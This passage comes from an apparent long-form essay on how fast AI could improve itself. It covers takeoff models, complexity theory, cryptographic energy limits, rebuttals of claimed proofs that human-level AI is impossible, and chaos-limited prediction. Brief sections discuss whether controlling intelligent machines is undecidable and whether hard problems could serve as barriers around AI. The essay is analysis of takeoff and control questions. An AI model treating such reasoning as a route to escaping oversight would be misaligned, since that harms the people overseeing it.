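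But whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and a player rated 400 points higher scores about ten times as much as the opponent. A steady rise in rating is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. The relevant measure for takeoff is how much more research a better AI gets done, and estimates of that vary widely. Davidson's settings imply that AI researchers make progress four times faster when their effective training compute grows tenfold. His second calculation, based partly on a survey of laboratory staff, gave a factor of 2.2.

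Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process without limit and the rest stays the same speed, the whole process can run at most ten times faster. If research in the table's top row, where k is 1.5, were capped at ten times its starting speed, each doubling from the fifth on would take longer than the one before, and the eleventh would take almost three years.

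Eth and Davidson consider two such bottlenecks, the months it takes to train a model from scratch and the computing power that experiments use, and find possible ways around both. But Thorstad's argument holds if even one bottleneck can't be removed, and that bottleneck may be one that nobody has identified yet.

### Faster machines and smarter ones

Effective compute puts faster thinking, more copies and greater intelligence on a single scale. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, argues that the first two can increase without the third. He calls a rapid increase in computing resources a "speed explosion" and imagines one inside a simulated society. If the computer speeds up the inhabitants and their surroundings equally, they notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. If it uses the extra power to add inhabitants, none of them becomes more intelligent, although the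 society as a whole might. If it speeds up only the inhabitants, they can think longer about each observation and should make better decisions. Hutter suspects that this improvement also has a limit, because there may be only so much to learn from a given amount of information.

Intelligence may have a maximum, as skill at checkers does. Hutter considers a measure of general intelligence that runs from 0 to 1, with the highest score going to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer can run. Machines could keep getting closer to AIXI without an intelligence explosion on that scale. Hutter doubts that humans are near the top, but he can't rule it out.

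Hutter also thinks an intelligence explosion is implausible on a fixed amount of computing power, even with better algorithms. Forethought assumes the opposite for its first 12 orders of magnitude. Hutter offers little argument for his view, but his objection exposes an assumption in the other forecasts. Davidson expects most progress in a software explosion to come from smarter AI rather than from more copies. He estimates how many extra colleagues would be as useful as making researchers slightly more capable, then assumes that further gains in ability keep adding to progress at the same rate. The data come from human researchers, so they can't show whether that rate holds far above human ability.

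### How long the factories would take

Making more chips requires more factories, which take longer to build than software takes to copy. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If they spent all of that value on more factories, and AI and robots supplied the labour, the stock of buildings and equipment would double in about two years. Growing it by five orders of magnitude would take about 17 doublings, or more than 30 years at that pace.

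Factories would probably get better at building factories. If their growth rate doubled after every three doublings, all 17 doublings would take about 12 years, or six if AI management halved the initial doubling time. Physics allows much faster growth, since a population of fruit flies can double in days, but factories would also have to make computer chips. On these assumptions, a takeoff that lasted months would have to depend mainly on software, because new factories would add little in that time.

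### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

By late 2025, people at Anthropic and OpenAI were reporting that AI had begun to speed up their work. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites an Anthropic survey in which researchers claimed that AI had more than doubled their productivity. It also cites a study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which found that people consistently overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo and his colleagues lowered their own estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, which made their forecast about two years later.

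METR also tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. This length has recently doubled about every four months, faster than before 2024. AI's help with research may not be the cause of the speed-up. Kokotajlo thought it very plausible that the cause was companies' greatly increased use of reinforcement learning, a method that trains AI by rewarding success. If so, he expected progress to slow again once that method took up most of their training compute. Growth in the supply of chips also makes the cause harder to identify.

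The AI Futures Project updated its forecast in 2026, about three months after publishing the model. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. These dates are judgments about where the trends lead, and faster progress could bring them forward even if AI contributed little to that progress.

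## Computational complexity: problems that stay hard for any intelligence

The pace of a takeoff depends on whether AI research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it. Nobody has measured this, but some writers look for the answer in computational complexity theory, which Walsh also drew on. For many useful problems, the known methods soon require more steps than any computer could perform as the problem gets larger. A superintelligence would face the same growth, so sceptics argue that it could not get far ahead of us.

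### How theorists measure hardness

Theorists describe a problem's size by a number n, such as the number of cities on a delivery route, and ask how quickly the number of steps a method needs grows with n. They usually count the steps for the hardest problem of each size, called the worst case. They also ignore constant factors, so a method that takes 5n² steps and one that takes 500n² count as equally good.

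The rate of growth determines how much a better computer helps. Suppose computing improves by a factor of 10¹², which is Forethought's central estimate for software. The table shows the largest problem a computer can solve before and after that improvement.

| Steps needed | Largest n with 10¹² steps | Largest n with 10²⁴ steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| n² | 1 million | 1 trillion | a million times larger |
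| n³ | 10,000 | 100 million | ten thousand times larger |
| 2ⁿ | 40 | 80 | 40 more |

In the last row, adding one to n doubles the work. Since 10¹² is about 40 doublings, n can grow by only about 40, however large it already was. A computer that could handle 1,000 cities would now handle about 1,040.

A method counts as fast if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the problems that have a fast method. The class NP contains those for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, whether or not it can quickly find one. For example, checking a completed Sudoku grid takes moments, even though solving a large one may take hours.

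A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. In 1971 Stephen Cook showed that such problems exist. He found a way to write the steps of checking a solution as one long logical formula. Some choice of true and false for the variables makes the formula true exactly when the original problem has a solution. A fast method for finding such choices would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is also NP-hard, as is packing the most valuable load into a bag with a weight limit.

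If any NP-hard problem had a fast method, P and NP would be the same class. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, partly because decades of searching for such a method haven't found one, but nobody has proved it.

AI has recently begun to change what people believe about how hard some problems are. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem, grows exponentially. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that a computer had checked the proof and that an independent group, including two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis, was to review it. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports that Anthropic also announced a disproof.

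If the result holds, 3-SAT is still not known to be in P, but the last row of the table understates how much the improvement in computing would help with it. If the running time grew as 2 to the power √n, for instance, the same improvement would make the largest solvable problem four times as large.

In November, OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P ≠ NP for algebraic calculations. This result does not imply that P ≠ NP, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off (Root.cz, *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, 2026).

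### Naam's argument

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the novelist and technology writer Ramez Naam argues that a near-instant takeoff is almost certainly impossible, because most interesting problems get disproportionately harder as they grow. His example is computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, about the same improvement as in the table, yet exact models are still impractical for systems with more than a few electrons. Chemists use approximations instead, but the computation needed for even the fastest and crudest of these grows with the square of the system's size.

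By analogy, Naam supposes that designing a mind of intelligence N takes work proportional to N². He originally concluded that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Readers objected that the AI could at least copy itself. Naam had divided by √2 where he should have multiplied. In his corrected version, the successor is 40% more intelligent than the AI, and the next is 19% more intelligent than that successor. The gains keep shrinking, and their combined effect approaches a single doubling.

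These figures assume that every generation has the same amount of time and does work in proportion to its intelligence. If designing an AI of intelligence N takes N² units of work, a team of intelligence 1 that designs an AI of intelligence 2 does 4 units in the time allowed. That AI can do 8 units, enough to design a successor of intelligence 2.8. The successor can do 11.3 units, which gives 3.4, and later generations approach 4.

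The ceiling comes from giving each generation a fixed amount of time. A mind of intelligence 4 that worked for twice as long could reach N² = 32 and build a successor of intelligence 5.7. If every generation takes as long as it needs, growth never stops, but each doubling of intelligence takes twice as long as the one before. In the previous section's model, this corresponds to k = 4, well above the value of 2 at which growth begins to slow.

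Naam's argument therefore depends on the value of k, which complexity theory does not specify. He takes N² from chemistry, and complexity theorists would class an n² problem as easy. Intel is some evidence for his view. Its engineers use its chips to help design the next ones, yet the time the chips took to double in power stayed roughly constant. But the engineers did not become more intelligent with each generation of chips, as AIs designing their successors would. Some researchers claim to have proved that building human-level AI is itself intractable, and the next section examines their proofs.

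In a follow-up post, Naam goes further and says that raising intelligence could well be exponentially hard. He compares it to the travelling-salesman problem (finding the shortest route through many cities) and to some cases of protein folding.

### The argument in eight steps

The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, fills in the steps that Naam and others leave out:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or similarly difficult.
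2. Agents can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving a slightly larger task brings only a slightly larger reward.
5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. An AI that became the best agent would therefore make little difference in the long run.
7. If each AI makes little difference, so do all of them together.
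8. AI will therefore have only small long-term effects.

Gwern accepts the logic but considers each of the first five steps questionable or false. He also rejects the step from one AI to many. A million copies of a human-level AI might solve no problem that people can't, but they could still transform the economy.

### Worst cases and good enough answers

If P ≠ NP, no fast method can find the exact answer to every instance of an NP-hard problem. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that somebody might still solve a particular instance by exploiting a pattern in it, settle for an approximate answer, or find a way to avoid the problem.

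In the travelling-salesman problem, the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ different round trips, and 60 cities allow about 7 × 10⁷⁹, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. But researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities. Their programs prove that enormous groups of routes can't contain the shortest one, then discard those groups without checking each route.

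By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible route. They can be sure of this without knowing the shortest route because they can calculate a lower bound on the length of any route.

Planning problems can be just as manageable. Gwern cites a 2012 program that translated a test problem about satellites into a logical formula with almost 20 million variables. Trying every combination of true and false values would take 2 to the power of 20 million steps, but the program found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation.

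Some hard problems stay hard even when an approximate answer is enough. In the traveling salesman problem, if the travel costs between cities can be any numbers, even guaranteeing a route at most a thousand times as expensive as the cheapest is NP-hard. Aaronson writes in *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll* that asking for the best possible solution often leads straight to the hard instances. Gwern's examples show that NP-hard tasks are not always infeasible, but they don't show that any particular task will be easy.

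### What AlphaFold solved

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to predict the shape from the chain. People sometimes say this problem was NP-hard and that AI solved it anyway.

In 1998, Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that a simplified version of protein folding is NP-hard. Their model protein is a string of beads on a cubic grid. Some beads repel water, and the task is to fold the string so that as many of these as possible end up next to each other. The result applies to methods that must work for every possible string, including the most difficult ones anyone could design.

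DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, presented in 2020, predicts the shapes of proteins found in nature. DeepMind trained it on well over 100,000 structures that biologists had already measured, and it also uses the amino-acid sequences of related proteins from other species. Its predictions are often about as accurate as laboratory measurements. But it does not guarantee the lowest-energy shape, and it tends to do worse on proteins with few known relatives.

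AlphaFold therefore doesn't contradict Berger and Leighton's theorem. A living cell needs its proteins to fold quickly and reliably, so evolution has probably eliminated most of the chains that would make the problem hard. Naam was right that some versions of protein folding are, as far as anyone knows, exponentially difficult, but biologists mostly needed to solve a different version, limited to proteins that evolved.

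### Faster code and more hardware

Even when the computation a problem requires grows at the same rate for two agents, one can be far faster than the other. Gwern notes that careful programming and specialised chips can make the same job several orders of magnitude faster, and that a powerful agent can also acquire more computers. Naam's model leaves out acquiring more computers, because each generation in it has a fixed amount of computation.

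This reply works well for problems whose running time grows as n² or n³. It is much weaker for those that really require 2ⁿ steps, because a million times more hardware adds only about 20 to the largest n an AI can handle. That makes almost no difference to a problem of size 10,000, for which the AI needs a better method or a different problem to solve.

Complexity theory is therefore a better guide to what agents can do than Gwern suggests when he writes that it offers "little guidance". If the best method for a task takes 2ⁿ steps, there is good reason to doubt that brute force will ever solve large instances. It does not follow that nobody can achieve the purpose behind the task.

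### Changing the problem

An engineer can often replace a hard problem with an easier one. Gwern's examples include warehouse robots, which may be worse than people at finding their way around. A company can put lines or barcodes on the floor so that the robots can always determine their location. Self-driving cars can make up for poor vision by measuring distances with lasers. A later section discusses the similar idea of controlling a process that nobody can predict.

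A commenter on *10 quick takes about AGI* suggests that intelligence must eventually come down to searching for the best answer by trial and error, so the number of possibilities would limit it. The post's author replies that engineers already design engines and processors without trying every possible arrangement of parts. They reuse working components and test each one separately. This shows that knowledge can shrink some searches enormously, but not that it can shrink every search an AI might need.

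### Small advantages and large rewards

Even if computational hardness kept an AI only slightly ahead of people, the AI might still win most contests with them, because a small advantage can decide who gets the whole reward. Gwern points out that a shipping company's profit may be only a few per cent of its revenue, so removing the last 1 or 2% of waste from its routes could put it well ahead of its rivals.

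Advantages also add up over repeated contests. A player with a 55% chance of winning each game has about an 84% chance of winning a 101-game match. Gwern makes the same point using the ratings of Magnus Carlsen and the best chess program of 2016. The program should score about 94% against him in single games, which gives it about a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match if draws are ignored.

The computation needed for perfect play in chess grows exponentially with the size of the board, and no program can play perfectly even on the ordinary board. Programs beat people because they make fewer and smaller mistakes. In activities that aren't contests, a small improvement may bring only a small gain. For example, an AI that is 1% better at forecasting demand for umbrellas will sell a few more umbrellas, and the gains won't necessarily compound.

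### "Hardness" in place of "intelligence"

Keith Adams (2026), who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, restates the sceptical case in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. He objects that nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence" because the word has no technical definition, whereas hardness has one that holds for any possible solver. He argues that a superintelligence would face hard problems everywhere, just as we do. If people want barriers around AI, he thinks they should build them out of hard problems, as cryptographers do.

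Adams is right that being clever does not reduce the work an exhaustive search requires. But if the same problems are hard for both people and machines, they give people no advantage. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson writes that P ≠ NP would limit all digital computers and plausibly human brains too. He adds that robots would not have to solve arbitrary NP problems quickly to defeat humanity, but would only need better rules of thumb than the ones we got from evolution. He describes human mathematics as a "hit-or-miss business" that also relies on such rules.

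Adams does not identify a hard problem that an AI would have to solve before it could do serious harm, and he admits that he has no ready way to apply cryptography to AI safety. His proposal to create barriers is more promising than his claim that they already exist in nature, because naturally occurring problems often have patterns that a solver can exploit, while cryptographers try to design problems without them.

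### Where hardness does bind

A cipher scrambles a message using a secret key, which is a string of random bits. NP-hardness is not enough to make a cipher secure, because it concerns only the worst case, whereas a secure cipher must resist attack for almost every key. If the cipher is well designed, no one can do better than trying the keys one at a time.

Landauer's limit gives the least energy an ordinary computer would need to go through every 128-bit key. There are 2¹²⁸, or 3.4 × 10³⁸, such keys. If the computer only counts through them, without testing any, and erases one bit for each, it needs about 10¹⁸ joules at 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. That is 270 terawatt-hours, or as much electricity as the world uses in three and a half days.

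Testing a key takes much more work than counting it. If each test erases 10,000 bits, the total rises to about 95 years of the world's electricity. Today's chips also release very roughly 100,000 times Landauer's minimum each time a logic gate operates, which raises the total to around ten million years of the world's electricity.

For 256-bit keys, the counting alone takes 3.3 × 10⁵⁶ joules. The Sun would need almost 3 × 10²² years to emit that much energy, and converting its entire mass to energy would yield only about half a billionth of it. The Earth-mass computer described earlier was fast enough to try every key, but if it had to erase a bit for each one, even at room temperature, it would use up the energy in its own mass after trying only one in every 600 trillion keys.

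A reversible computer could in principle avoid this energy use, because counting loses no information, but it would still need time. A billion machines that each tested 10¹⁸ keys per second would take over 10,000 years to try every 128-bit key. An ordinary computer in deep space could run at about 3 kelvin without a refrigerator, which would cut the minimum energy a hundredfold. Neither approach would make it practical to search all 256-bit keys.

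Quantum computers do not simply try every key at once, although people often describe them that way. *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World* (Aaronson, 2004) shows that a quantum computer cannot quickly solve NP-complete problems (the NP-hard problems that are themselves in NP) if it can only test candidate answers. Grover's algorithm, the quantum search mentioned earlier, still cuts the number of steps to about the square root of what a classical search would need.

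A quantum search for a 128-bit key would take about 2⁶⁴ steps, which must run one after another. At a microsecond per step, the search would last almost 600,000 years, and splitting it among a million quantum computers would make it only a thousand times faster. A 256-bit key would take about 2¹²⁸ steps.

All these figures assume the cipher has no shortcut. Nobody has proved this for any practical cipher, and a general proof would also prove that P ≠ NP. If P = NP were proved, shortcuts would exist, but they might be too slow to use. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the U.S. standards agency NIST, made this point in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). For example, a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as fast in complexity theory, but for a 128-bit key it would need more than 10²¹⁰ steps, far more than trying every key.

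Public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret, has more structure for an attacker to exploit. The widely used RSA system depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Factoring is not known to be NP-hard, and a large enough quantum computer could do it quickly. Governments and companies have therefore begun to replace RSA with systems based on other problems, including some about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

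In November 2026, Anthropic published an AI-assisted result on lattice problems, after rumours that AI had broken modern encryption. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) reports that a group of prominent cryptographers found no practical break. The new attack would take more computation against the current standards than attacks already known. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door* (Parekh, 2026), U.S. agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but still urged organisations to upgrade their encryption immediately.

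Even with an unbroken cipher, a system's security usually also depends on the software, the hardware and the people who use them.

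## Claimed proofs that human-level AI is impossible

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, that machine learning cannot feasibly produce a human-like mind. They accept that thinking is a kind of computation, so a machine could in principle do it, but they claim that finding the right program by learning from data would take an astronomical amount of time.

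### The Ingenia theorem

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect records of human behaviour and can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent. Each record pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Both are written as strings of 0s and 1s, and the situation's string has n digits. Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that picks human-like behaviour in new situations.

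The program doesn't have to be good. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like in any situation, random guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better. In symbols, a program A must satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n),

where s is a random situation, B is the set of all behaviours and Bₛ is the set of human-like ones. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of n. The learning method may also fail most of the time.

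Van Rooij and her colleagues then show that a fast method for this task would also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. In that problem, a solver receives strings of n digits, each labelled 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the solver has to work out which is true.

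A fast learning method for Ingenia's task would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. The solver would treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run the method several times, and test the resulting programs on new examples. If the best program clearly beat a coin toss, a perfect program would have to exist. But Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, assuming that NP-hard problems have none even for methods that make random choices, so Ingenia's task has no fast solution either.

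Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind, or even a complete human capacity such as language. They argue that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because fast methods for making the pieces and joining them would together be a fast method for making the whole. They call today's systems "decoys" that seem human-like only until somebody tests them rigorously.

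### Where the proof breaks

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the symbol D changes meaning during the argument. D stands for the pattern of human behaviour in the description of Ingenia's task, but for any pattern from which a computer can quickly generate examples in the proof. The proof shows that no fast method can learn every such pattern, which computer scientists already believed, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the patterns that are hard to learn. The journal that published the theorem published this rebuttal in 2026.

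A learning method that works on every pattern must break every cipher, whereas one that imitates people only has to learn how people behave. Suppose each string is labeled with one digit of its encrypted version, and the key is secret. A short program that contains the key predicts every label, but a learner that sees only examples has to break the cipher to do better than random guessing.

The two meanings of D are easy to confuse because the paper never defines "human-like" mathematically. Nothing in the proof refers to humans, so Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The same proof then implies that no computer can feasibly learn to label those photographs, although a neural network had learned to do it well by 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

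The paper and an online post by van Rooij suggest one defence, which is that the proof covers only patterns a computer can sample quickly. Guerzhoy answers that this excludes too little, because ciphers and streams of nonsense that no person would write also meet the condition.

Another possible defence is that people can encrypt messages with pen and paper, so some human behaviour is unlearnable. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody could learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret, random key. But other people couldn't predict them either, so this failure would not make an AI less human-like.

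Van Rooij and her colleagues also argue that real engineers must face a harder problem than Ingenia does, because their data are messier. But a real engineer needs a method that works on human behaviour, while Ingenia's has to work on every pattern, so the theorem sets no minimum difficulty for the real task. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that the task is feasible, and he leaves open whether somebody could repair the proof by using facts about how people behave.

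### The no-free-lunch theorem

Sceptics sometimes cite an older result, the no-free-lunch theorem. Averaged over all possible problems, no learning method does better than any other.

For example, suppose a learner has to predict a yes-or-no answer from three yes-or-no facts. The facts can combine in eight ways, and each combination could have either answer, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. After the learner has seen the answers for seven combinations, two rules still fit, and they give opposite answers for the eighth, so any prediction is right under one and wrong under the other. If all 256 rules are equally likely, every learner gets half of the unseen cases right on average, even one that always predicts the opposite of what the pattern so far suggests.

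The average gives every rule the same weight, and almost all rules have no pattern. With 20 facts instead of three, there are about a million combinations and about 2^1,000,000 possible rules. Hardly any of these rules can be described in much less space than a complete list of their answers.

The world is far more regular than that. In a photograph, neighbouring points usually have similar colours, and a cat looks much the same on the left of the picture as on the right. Convolutional networks, the type that succeeded on ImageNet in 2012, are designed around assumptions like these. They would do worse than other methods on pictures that broke the assumptions, but nobody needs to label such pictures. Guerzhoy points out that an argument that learning must fail in our universe needs evidence about our universe, which the theorem doesn't provide.

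Van Rooij and her colleagues avoid part of this problem by guaranteeing that a program of limited length can do Ingenia's task. This excludes most of the patternless rules but not the ciphers.

### The cost of one step

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, make a narrower claim about language models. A language model writes one token at a time, and to choose each one it compares every token in the text so far with every other. If there are N tokens and the model represents each by d numbers, this takes about N² × d operations, whatever the text is about. Sikka and Sikka gave a small model several 17-token prompts, and it performed exactly 109,243,372,873 operations for each.

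They infer that a model can't properly carry out a task that needs more operations than this. If a prompt of length N contains a task whose number of operations grows as n³ or faster, where n is less than N, they say the model "will unavoidably hallucinate". They count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it by luck.

One of the paper's examples is multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers, which takes n³ multiplications by the usual method. But a prompt that contains both tables has at least 2n² tokens, so by the paper's own formula, one step of the model takes at least 4n⁴ × d operations, more than the task needs.

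A more general problem is that these arguments compare a whole task with a single step of the model. A model takes another step for every token it writes, so 10,000 tokens of working give it 10,000 steps. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that an idealised language model can solve any problem in P by writing out its working, in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Training might still fail to produce such a model, but the limited computation in each step doesn't rule it out.

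Sikka and Sikka doubt that writing out intermediate steps helps models enough, because each step still has the same limit and models can't write enough tokens for many complex tasks. They cite an experiment by Apple researchers in which models failed on larger versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves to shift n discs. With 20 discs, that is over a million moves. The length of the answer is an obstacle, but most people would also fail to write out that many moves. A person or a model could instead write a short program that prints them all within seconds.

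Tools like this matter because Sikka and Sikka also apply their theorem to AI agents, many of which can run programs. The programs' operations take place on an ordinary processor, outside the model. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more than a single model, and they mention systems that combine models with other software, but their theorem makes no exception for agents that use such software.

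They also argue that one agent can't check another's work. For example, they say that confirming a route through many cities is the shortest requires comparing it with every other route. This is true only if the checker uses no shortcuts, which they assume. But the programs that solved the 85,900-city problem used shortcuts, and an agent could run one of those programs.

### Undecidable questions

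Other arguments start from undecidable problems, as one of Walsh's did. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether the program will eventually stop. Many particular programs are still easy to judge, such as one that prints a single word and ends.

In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued that nobody can guarantee control over intelligent machines in general, because a method that did so would also solve Turing's halting problem. They relied on Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to nearly every question about what a program computes. Fox (2024) replies in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem doesn't in general settle whether a machine has a given trait, such as being contained or moral, so a general test for such traits may be possible. Even without one, a developer only needs to prove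 something about the system it plans to run, and can design that system to make the proof easier.

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) uses a similar method to show that every language model must give some false answers. In a simple version of the argument, somebody numbers all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the correct answer to each question as something other than the reply of the model with the same number. Every model is then wrong at least once. But these "correct" answers are chosen only to contradict the models, so the argument doesn't show how often a model would be wrong about medicine or history. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues for the claim in its title partly by warning against drawing practical conclusions from arguments of this type.

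Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI can be accurate, be trusted and reason at human level all at once. An AI is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

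The proof describes a program, G, that takes as input another program and a record of the AI judging that program. If the record is genuine and the AI's verdict is that the program always stops, G runs the program on this same input and returns an output different from the program's. Otherwise G stops at once. If the AI is accurate, G always stops, because it runs only programs that always stop. But the AI can never give that verdict on G. If it did, somebody could give G its own code and the record of the verdict, and G would have to return an output different from its own, which is impossible. People who trust the AI can therefore prove that G always stops, while the AI has to answer "don't know".

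The proof is sound, but it defines human-level reasoning so strictly that an AI falls short by failing on G alone. People succeed on G only by assuming that the AI is accurate. If a computer could simulate a person who never made mistakes, that person would be stuck on a version of G in the same way. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose went further and argued that human insight exceeds what any computer can do. A standard objection is that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound.

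### Would the proof rule out a brain?

Guerzhoy's ImageNet example tests a proof against a system that already exists. Human brains provide another test, since a valid proof can't rule out something that exists. Children learn to behave like people, partly by watching them. Ingenia may use any learning method, including whatever method a child's brain uses, so a theorem that ruled out Ingenia's success would seem to rule out the child's success too.

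Van Rooij and her colleagues could answer that evolution had solved most of the problem before the child was born. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) applies the test to evolution too. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures that use language. If producing them was intractable, either P = NP or humans exist through an exponentially unlikely accident. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in the accident. A simpler explanation is that producing a human-level mind was never intractable. Producing one may still be slow, since evolution took billions of years.

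Existing language models also raise doubts about the Ingenia theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues claim that today's systems fail even its low standard, yet these models predict the next word of unfamiliar human writing far better than chance. No finite test can strictly refute a theorem about how difficulty grows, but writing is a form of human behaviour, and these predictions show that the models have learned a good deal of it.

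The other arguments also fail as proofs that human-level AI is impossible, because the limits they cite apply to people too. A brain predicts no better than a coin toss when averaged over all possible worlds, but it predicts this one well. A person who has to answer in one second can't multiply large matrices, but can do it with pen and paper. People also write working programs without a general solution to the halting problem. A limit that rules out some ability in AI without also contradicting what people can do has to concern something no brain can do, such as trying every 256-bit key or, perhaps, forecasting the weather months ahead.

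## Chaos: how far ahead anything can be predicted

Day-by-day weather forecasts fail within a few weeks because the atmosphere is chaotic. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, so two starting states that no instrument could tell apart soon lead to quite different outcomes. A forecaster who knew every law of physics would still go wrong, because no measurement of the starting state is perfect.

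In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew all the forces of nature and the position of everything in it, and could therefore predict the future with certainty. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos would keep even a superintelligence far short of this.

### The prediction horizon

Suppose a forecaster measures the starting state with an error δ, and errors grow at a rate λ. After a time t, the error is δ multiplied by e to the power λt. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches the largest tolerable size, Δ, which happens at

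t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

If Δ is as large as the system's ordinary variation, this time is the prediction horizon, after which a forecast is no better than the system's long-run statistics.

Better measurement makes δ smaller, but the horizon grows only with the logarithm of the improvement. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds ln(1000)/λ, which is about ten times as long as an error takes to double. If errors double every day, the forecaster gains about ten days and needs another thousandfold improvement to gain ten more. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes error growth as ignorance that spreads leftwards through the digits of a number until it reaches the tens place. Each extra correct digit in the first measurement delays this by the same amount of time.

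No matter how intelligent it is, a forecaster that only watches a system can't change the system's Lyapunov exponent, λ. A superintelligence could design better instruments and calculate more accurately, but how far ahead it could predict would grow only logarithmically with those improvements in accuracy.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) analyzes a ball bouncing without friction among three round discs of radius R. The discs stand in a triangle, with a gap of at least L between each pair, and the player wants to keep the ball among them for as long as possible.

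If the ball's path misses the centre of a disc of radius R by a distance b, the ball hits where the surface is tilted by an angle θ, with b = R sin θ. A second ball, on a path shifted by a tiny distance db, hits where the tilt differs by dθ = db/(R cos θ). Each ball leaves at the same angle to the surface as it arrived, so the two paths now differ in direction by 2dθ. After travelling a distance L to the next disc, the balls are 2L dθ apart, which is at least 2L/R times the original shift because cos θ is never more than 1.

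With discs of radius 2 cm and gaps of 5 cm, each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. Twelve bounces multiply it by at least 5¹², or about 244 million, so an error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, grows to 2.4 cm, which is enough for a ball aimed at the middle of a disc to miss it.

| Error at the start | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3 |
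| 0.001 millimetres | 6 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ metres (an atom) | 12 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ metres | 22 |

Heninger thinks no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, because he thinks the uncertainty principle prevents anyone from knowing the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom. This is too strict for such a heavy object. The principle limits how precisely position and velocity can both be known, and it allows more precision for heavier objects. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the best compromise between the two leaves an error of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, as in the last row of the table. But ten million times more precision adds only ten more bounces, and air currents and vibrations would ruin the forecast long before that.

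### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

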